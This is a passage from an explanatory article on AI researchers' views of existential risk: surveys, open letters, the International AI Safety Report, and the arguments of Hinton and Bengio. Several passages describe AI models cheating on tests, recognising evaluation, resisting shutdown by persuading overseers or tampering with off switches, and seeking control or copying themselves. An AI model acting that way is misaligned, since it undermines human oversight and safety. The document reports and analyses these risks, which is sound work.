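The survey also described Stuart Russell's King Midas problem, in which a machine does what people literally ask for but not what they actually want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Still, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. "Safety research" meant any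 work done mainly to reduce AI's risks, so a researcher could support more of it without believing in existential risk.

Fifty-five percent of respondents also said that concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". More than half of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so some probably think both that the danger is real and that most people who worry about it are confused.

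### Two surveys by other groups

In autumn 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, including some who had taken part in the first ESPAI, and 524 (17%) replied. The survey repeated the ESPAI question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability was 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one.

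That is less than half the ESPAI median of 5%, although the population and the question were nearly the same. The difference probably shows roughly how much a median this small can vary between surveys when opinion has hardly changed. Researchers could instead have become less worried between 2016 and 2019 and then more worried again by 2022, but nothing obvious would explain that. In both surveys, the typical researcher thought catastrophe unlikely but didn't rule it out.

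In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The target population was 6,323 people. Of the 327 who answered, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

Most ESPAI respondents gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction, while most language researchers said that even a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war was not plausible. The wording may explain some of the gap. The statement given to the language researchers covered only disasters caused by AI's own decisions, so someone worried mainly about misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, could disagree with it. It also excluded dangers that would take longer than this century to arrive. The language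 researchers who responded were about 5% of the population the survey targeted, so they may not represent it well.

The answer format may also have affected the results. "Plausible" has no fixed meaning, so someone who thinks the chance is 3% could honestly answer yes or no. The language researchers could simply answer no, but a cautious scientist asked for a percentage may feel that 0% claims too much and enter a small number instead. If so, the ESPAI's 5% partly reflects reluctance to call anything impossible, and the 36% is a better estimate of how many researchers were actually concerned. The surveys can't settle this because no group answered both questions.

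Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, close to the 68% of optimists in the ESPAI, and 17% were pessimistic. But the professors gave only their overall outlook, and the ESPAI shows that people who are optimistic overall can still have considerable concern about the worst case.

### Objections and replies

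Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had argued in 2015 that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

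He is right about the long-run question. A researcher who thinks HLMI will never exist has to assume that it will and then say how badly things would go, and a newspaper may report the answer without that condition. But the three extinction questions are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and don't require that assumption, so a researcher who thought dangerous machines impossible could answer zero. The median answers to those questions were at least as high as the median for the long-run question, so the assumption cannot explain the result.

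Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not require them to justify their numbers. He wanted funding for research that would assess each risk properly. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In the FAQ, she adds that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The two positions are compatible, because a survey can refute a claim about what researchers believe without replacing the analysis Dietterich wanted.

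Five out of six people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that its 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people. University College London's later survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts recruited respondents well by the usual standards, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

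In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those roughly 1,560 people were about 8% of all the researchers AI Impacts reached, and without assumptions about non-respondents, the survey establishes only that share. For a majority of everyone invited to hold the same view, about 49% of non-respondents would also have to hold it. If the share among non-respondents were more than nine percentage points lower than among respondents, the majority would become a minority. If non-respondents were only half as likely to hold the view, about a third of the whole group would still hold it. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk than that most do.

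Some evidence suggests that the views of those who replied differ little from the views of those who did not. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. But researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, and seniority made little difference. Among those with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as among everyone else. The share was slightly lower, 48%, among people who had worked in their field for more than 20 years. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a higher median, 10%, and people in Asia were somewhat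 less likely to reply, so correcting for this would raise the estimate.

These checks cover what people's public profiles show, but the worry is about opinions, which profiles don't show. A more direct test uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% said "a great deal". Among those who said "a little" or "very little" (the latter came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this"), the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, so activists probably did not produce the 5% figure.

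This is the best reply to the charge of bias, but it also supports Dietterich. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as the whole group, careful thought can't have had much effect on the group's answer. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. They may have learned something that raised their estimate, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

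Apart from non-response bias, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Even a 100% response rate would not correct this, because people who think machines will never be very intelligent have less reason to become AI researchers.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American that the six venues do not include the leading AI ethics conferences. She also ignored her own invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who email her asking for more work, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. The citation figures support her suspicion about who replies, but they do not show that this changes the results. Her point about ethics conferences is fair, and researchers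 who publish there might well have been more sceptical of extinction and more concerned about present harms. Including them would have made the sample broader but less purely technical.

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and from Effective Altruism Funds. Both are linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics suspect that these ties influenced the survey questions. Some researchers may also have replied because they recognised the organisers.

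Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the survey's money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results for the funders. She also says that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and a well-known AI safety institute. Response rates before reminders were similar, at 8% to 9%, though Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

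Readers can check some of her work themselves. AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers, which allowed Kauk to reanalyse them, and it registered its plans for the 2023 analysis in advance. Public data make it hard to distort the results, but an organisation can still choose questions that reflect its own interests. AI Impacts plainly chose to ask about extinction because it thinks extinction matters.

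Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI would be able to do. He thought such vague ideas distracted people from more urgent problems.

AI Impacts has a good answer on the order of the questions, since half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Adding a mechanism to the question did not lower the estimates either, since the version about failure to control AI had the highest median. But van Erven is right that nobody can tell what respondents were picturing. Grace concedes this in the FAQ, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction is a small part of what people had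 in mind. If so, "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is a misleading summary, even though the 5% figure is accurate.

### What the percentages mean

The most serious challenge to the survey numbers is a 2023 experiment in which estimates changed greatly with the form of the question. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Estimates of the risk from AI fell by nearly as large a factor.

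The examples and the answer format changed together, so the result does not show which mattered more, or which answer is better. Percentages may push people towards whole numbers between 0 and 100, where 5% feels small. But someone who has just read about lightning may feel that extinction ought to be rarer still, and pick a huge number for the odds against it with no more thought than the first group gave to 5%. It seems likely that many of these people had no settled estimate and that their answers depended mostly on how the question was asked.

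Whether this applies to AI researchers is uncertain, because the ESPAI has only asked them for percentages. AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking they mean roughly what they write:

- A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of those stand for tiny fractions too.
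- If meeting examples of rare events made people cut their estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest numbers, and they give slightly higher ones.
- The effect is extreme, and Grace knows of only one study that has found it.

The first two would be convincing if researchers had a definite small number in mind and reported it badly, but they are less convincing if respondents had no number in mind. The third is better evidence, although people who think a lot about AI risk are not typical. AI Impacts could largely settle the question by giving the odds version to a random part of its next sample, as it already does with other wordings.

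In the ESPAI, the wording of a question greatly affected AI researchers' forecasts. In each round, some respondents forecast when machines would reach HLMI, which requires them to beat people at every *task*. Others forecast when machines would beat people at every *occupation*, which the survey calls full automation of labour. The table gives the year by which each group, on average, saw a 50% chance of its milestone.

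| Round | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people in 2047, they can do all of a surgeon's job then, and there should be nothing left to automate over the next 69 years. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what is feasible and to ignore how quickly employers would adopt it.

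Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about tasks produced a forecast of about 25 years and the question about occupations one of more than 90. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also made forecasts for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of everything a job involves.

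The forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for given years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two and also depends on choices made in the analysis. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through the three points each person supplies, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

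The answers about extinction have been more consistent than the predicted dates. Across four questions in 2023, the medians were all 5% or 10%. But those questions were much more alike than a question asking for a percentage and one asking for odds. The agreement shows that the 5% doesn't depend on one phrase, but a very different way of asking might still change it.

### How the forecasts have fared

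Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against events while there is still time to use the result. Researchers' forecasts of what AI would be able to do can be checked, and some have gone badly wrong. In 2023 a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues give the time until researchers saw a 50% chance of each task, including the following:

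| Task | Years from 2023 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved in November 2026, three years into the 27 years forecast. The survey's full description requires the AI to solve the problem without further human input, so a proof that Alpöge helped to guide doesn't strictly meet it. OpenAI came closer to meeting that requirement in October, when it posted papers by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model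 had mostly received a single prompt for each problem. The forecast for publishable theorems looks far too late as well, although that task also requires the AI to think of the theorems itself, and people supplied these problems.

Researchers gave ranges of dates, so a 50% date of 2050 can allow a small chance of 2026, and an early arrival would not refute such a forecast. Even so, two of the hardest tasks on the list have come within reach, or nearly so, about two decades before the date researchers thought most reasonable.

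Some forecasts in the first round were wrong in a similar way. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so at the end of 2022. Other forecasts were too early. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but in 2023 they were still forecasting when this would happen. On this evidence, they underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in at least some physical work.

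Grace and colleagues report that the newer forecasts were later than those from 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare. AI Impacts kept every task on the list, including any that AI could already do, and respondents in 2023 could only give future dates, so the forecasts for those tasks were bound to move later. The overall shift therefore might not mean that the 2016 group was too optimistic.

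These misses matter for existential risk mainly because of timing. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If they were as wrong about HLMI as about mathematics, there is much less time to make it safe than they assumed. If physical work holds machines back, there may be more time, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including wiring a house. The forecasting record gives no comparable reason to raise or lower the 5% estimate, since people can misjudge when a machine will arrive and still be right about how dangerous it will be.

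## Public statements by researchers since 2023, and those who refused to sign

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, thousands of people signed a letter asking companies to pause the training of more powerful models, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about human extinction. Other researchers refused to sign, including Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

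### Two changes of mind

In the 2010s, Bengio complained about "fear-mongering" over AI. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he assumed human-level AI was decades to centuries away for most of a career that began in 1986. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument for loss of control, but did not change his work. He thought the danger was distant and was glad other people were studying it.

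When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its failures. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably just used more computing power and better or more data. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak quotes him in April 2023 as saying that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier.

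Bengio had known Russell's argument for years, but he first changed his mind about how soon it would matter. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He suspects that many researchers avoid this conclusion because it is painful to think their life's work might be harmful. He admits that his own judgement is probably biased too, and mentions that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

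Hinton's change of mind became public on 1 May 2023. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work because it can be hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing it. He had told Google of his decision in March, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away and no longer did. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public before he resigned. (For both men's arguments, see "Reasons researchers give for taking the risk seriously".)

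These events changed the public debate more than they changed average opinion in the field, which had not become more pessimistic by the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. But two of the most cited computer scientists in the world were now among those giving the warning, so critics could no longer attribute it mainly to outsiders.

### Three texts and their signatories

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
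| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public from | Late March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction | None in the statement itself; a preamble lists several, including extinction |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
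| How long | At least six months | Not applicable | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Signatures | 27,565 by 5 May 2023 | More than 350 at release | More than 700 at release, 134,015 by June 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to pause immediately and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, ways to trace AI-generated content, and legal liability for harm. Its main text does not mention extinction. Its organisers quoted OpenAI's remark that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and replied, "That point is now," but the leading companies did not pause.

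The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence text because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. The statement proposes no policy and gives no probability or date. It also does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone worried about engineered viruses could sign it as readily as someone worried about loss of control.

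The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's copy lists these as two separate conditions. Researchers have disagreed about the danger for more than seventy years, so the first condition alone could keep the ban in place for a very long time. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Its preamble mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction, which gives people several reasons to sign.

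More than 100 AI professors had signed the extinction statement when it came out. Of the first 50 names on the Center's list, 15 are professors whom it classes as AI scientists, and five are chief executives of AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute picked out about 110 prominent signatories of the pause letter, of whom roughly 30 are professors of AI or computer science, including Bengio, Russell, Bart Selman and Andrew Barto. Mostaque, Elon Musk and a few DeepMind researchers also signed the letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

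Some people who had once seemed relaxed about the risk, or had left it out of their books, also signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, and Ian Goodfellow, whose textbook with Bengio does not discuss the risk. Eric Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the sceptical 2009 AAAI panel, signed too.

The Future of Life Institute says the supporters of the 2025 statement include eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon did too. Because so many signatories are from outside the field, the total of 134,015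 measures public support and shows very little about AI researchers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign this text either. A later statement came from company staff, and *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) records 1,134 signatories in July 2026 (see "Warnings from researchers inside AI companies").

### What a signature shows

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. For the resulting paper, *Why They're Worried*, they received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory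 had not read the whole letter.

Most of these people wanted to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down, since no company wanted to do so while its competitors carried on. James Koppel, who was extremely worried about existential risk, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

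This was a student project, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, so "a large majority" is not a reliable estimate for all the signatories. The project still shows that not everyone who signed expected a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute (2023) itself said that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter.

The extinction statement is much shorter, but it still left room for misunderstanding. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it without believing that AI could cause extinction. Two days after the statement appeared, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he took to mean a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

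Schneier's case is probably unusual, since the word "extinction" is hard to miss. But people who read the sentence carefully could still sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% might reason that 0.1% of eight billion people is eight million, somewhat more than the Covid-19 deaths that countries officially reported. They could then conclude that the risk deserves priority even though extinction will almost certainly not happen. The signatures are good evidence that many eminent researchers do not regard the risk as silly, but they do not show whether those researchers agree about its size.

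A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Hinton did not sign the pause letter because of his job. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might also refuse to support a ban, perhaps because they expect other countries to ignore it. Nobody can work out what share of the field 100 professors represent without knowing how many people the organisers asked.

### Refusals and counter-statements

LeCun's name appeared on the pause letter for a while because pranksters had added it. They also added China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. LeCun said that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. Neither he nor the leaders of Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, signed the extinction statement in May. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely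 because it did not exist yet.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, did not sign the extinction statement either. In a June 2023 debate in Toronto against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, she and LeCun argued that AI research does not pose an existential threat (see "Reasons researchers give for doubting the risk"). LeCun now disagreed about the risk with both Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio and LeCun had both signed the much milder 2015 open letter on AI safety.

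Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter became public, four of the paper's authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines.

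They wanted regulators to focus on harm that was already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and a few people gaining ever more power. They would require companies to document their training data and be accountable for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say in decisions about AI.

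Gebru and colleagues overstate their case in claiming that the letter addresses none of these harms. The letter begins its list of worries with propaganda and lost jobs, and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They are right that it presents the machines as the main danger. Their objection is partly about priorities, and someone who thinks extinction is possible could share it. But they also call the digital minds "imaginary", so they evidently thought the danger remote or unreal as well.

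One of the four, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The letter does not specify whether to measure a model by the computing it required, its test scores or something else, and a company would need to know this to obey the pause.

In early April, 19 current and former presidents and officers of AAAI published their own letter. It is often counted among the counter-statements, though it does not mention the pause. Offering a "balanced perspective," the signatories wrote that AI already helps with cancer screening and protein research but also makes errors, gives biased recommendations, threatens privacy, helps criminals and affects jobs. They asked for sensible regulation, more safety research, and better university access to companies' models. They mentioned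 "longer-term effects" without describing any, and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

The omission does not show that all 19 signatories rejected those dangers. Selman had signed the pause letter shortly before, and Horvitz signed the extinction statement the following month. Thomas Dietterich, who also signed the AAAI letter, had long been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. They could agree on a list of problems that hardly anyone in the field disputes. The letter is good evidence of how AAAI's leaders wanted the public to see AI, but not of what they privately expected.

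### The charge of self-interest

Critics soon asked why companies would warn that their own products might kill everyone. They suggested that the companies wanted publicity, since a product powerful enough to end the world might appeal to investors, or that they wanted regulation that would suit them, since large firms can afford licences and safety tests that smaller competitors may not be able to. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman had told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Timnit Gebru objected that the people warning about rogue AI were the same ones who had put billions of dollars into AI.

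Critics made a different version of the charge against the pause letter. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that because GPT-4 was thought to be the strongest model, a pause on anything stronger would mainly hold back OpenAI while other companies, including some that employed signatories, caught up. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021.

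One reply is that many signatories had nothing to gain in this way. Professors do not sell AI models, and Hinton left Google before signing the extinction statement. Gebru and colleagues, however, described academics as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", whose companies fund much AI research. Some academics also work for AI companies; David Silver, for instance, was both a professor at University College London and a researcher at Google DeepMind. But dependence on company money would normally make professors reluctant to call the companies' products dangerous, so it is a poor explanation for why so many did.

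The charge is more plausible for the chief executives. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one text that committed them to nothing specific, and signed neither the pause letter nor the proposed ban. They might have done this because they wanted publicity without obligations, or because they sincerely feared the technology but thought a pause would hand the lead to someone less careful. Their signatures alone cannot show which. Self-interest could also explain a refusal, since Meta had reason to oppose rules that might restrict its models. A cynical warning can still be correct, so the charge is a reason to discount these signatures as evidence, but it has no bearing on the argument for the risk itself.

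### The *International AI Safety Report*

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a scientific review of the risks from advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated advisers for the latest edition. The writers had full control over the content and made no policy recommendations.

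Well-known sceptics contributed to the review, which could otherwise have been one-sided because Bengio was by then a prominent campaigner. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had called the pause letter misleading in March 2023. Kapoor helped to write both full editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Dietterich, Hinton and Russell.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". It attributed the disagreement to differing views on whether anyone would soon build sufficiently capable AI agents and whether methods for controlling them would be ready in time. It cited the extinction statement as evidence of concern but noted that the statement does not refer to loss of control. It also said that expert opinion could offer some guidance while research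 was scarce, but could not replace research. Dietterich had said much the same about surveys.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presented the work of 96 experts who "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's abilities and risks. They broadly agreed that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. Some thought this implausible within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but that it would be so severe that it deserved attention anyway.

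The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, drew on more evidence than the first, especially from experiments in which models could tell a test from real use or found ways to cheat on the test. It again found no immediate risk of loss of control from current systems, but called the likelihood, nature and timing of the future risk uncertain. Experts' views on the likelihood still varied widely, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy. Models had misbehaved in laboratories, but the contributors could not tell whether more capable ones would do so on a dangerous scale.

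They also explained that the danger depends on a model's circumstances as well as its abilities: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach (such as the internet or cloud computers), and what its owners permit it to do (such as run code or move money). A model with access to cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Two researchers could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about the risk, because one expects companies to restrict these permissions and the other expects competition to loosen them.

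## Reasons researchers give for taking the risk seriously

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the same statements in 2023 and 2025, but their reasons for alarm differ. Hinton's main reason is how much digital machines can learn, and Bengio's is how companies train them. Other researchers think people could die or lose power even if machines always obeyed. Many add that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify large precautions.

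### Hinton on digital intelligence

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton (2023) begins by contrasting computers with brains. The same program can run on many machines, so what it has learned survives when one of them breaks, whereas what a person has learned depends on one particular brain and dies with it. People can pass on knowledge only by getting others to imitate them, which is slow.

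Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster than people can. A network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Suppose two copies read different documents, and training on them would raise a certain weight by 0.3 in one copy and lower it by 0.1 in the other. If both copies instead raise the weight by the average, 0.1, each learns something from documents it has never read. Thousands of copies can do the same. Geoffrey Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and he concludes that digital intelligence may soon far exceed ours.

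Companies already train models in roughly this way, so the first part of the argument is well supported. The conclusion is less certain, because knowing more is not the same as reasoning better, and a network must train on far more words than a child hears before it can hold a conversation. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have weakened this objection since Hinton wrote.

Hinton also doubts that people could control such machines. In a December 2024 interview with the Nobel Prize organisation (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), he said the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Even in that case, he said, the gap in intelligence is small and it took a lot of evolution to make the control possible.

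This argument relies on very few cases, and none is much like AI. Gorillas did not design people or choose what people would learn. Hinton replies that engineers don't design neural networks in the usual sense either, because training one is more like bringing up a child than writing software. But he says in the interview that researchers can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, which nobody can do with a person. Researchers therefore have some control that parents lack, although these measurements are less reliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

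In July 2025, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub. A grown tiger can kill its owner, so the owner has to be sure it will never want to. He sees no chance of building AI that is smarter than people but unable to wipe them out. An off switch might not help, because the AI could persuade the people guarding the switch not to use it, or interfere with the mechanism.

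Hinton uses a version of instrumental convergence to explain why a machine would want to harm anyone. Someone who wants to travel from Britain to North America, for example, acquires the subgoal of getting to an airport. Hinton expects AI systems that can set their own subgoals to find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", as MIT Sloan quotes him.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a more recent example in which people ask an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton thought a moderately intelligent system would decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that they wanted a better world to live in. But he expected even a benevolent superintelligence to take control much of the time to get things done. That would disempower people, though many would consider it far better than extinction.

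The weakest step in the argument is the claim that real systems will seek control because it is useful, however they are trained. The published researchers surveyed in 2023 doubted this but did not rule it out.

Hinton's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is has changed less than his estimate of how soon it might come. In December 2024 he raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years from 10% to as much as 20%, according to Macao News (2024). In September 2026, responding to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable guess but that nobody really knew how to make an estimate. He had once thought the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. If his 10% also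 covers about a decade, he has become more pessimistic even though the number is no higher.

Hinton said in 2024 that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that his public estimate of 10–20% took into account the opinions of people who thought it was lower. Anyone who counts his 10–20% alongside those people's estimates is therefore partly counting their opinions twice.

### Bengio on goals nobody chose

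Stuart Russell's main worry is that people will give machines the wrong objective. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, share it, but argue that a system could also acquire a harmful goal when its stated objective was right. They are concerned with AI agents, and describe several ways in which training could go wrong:

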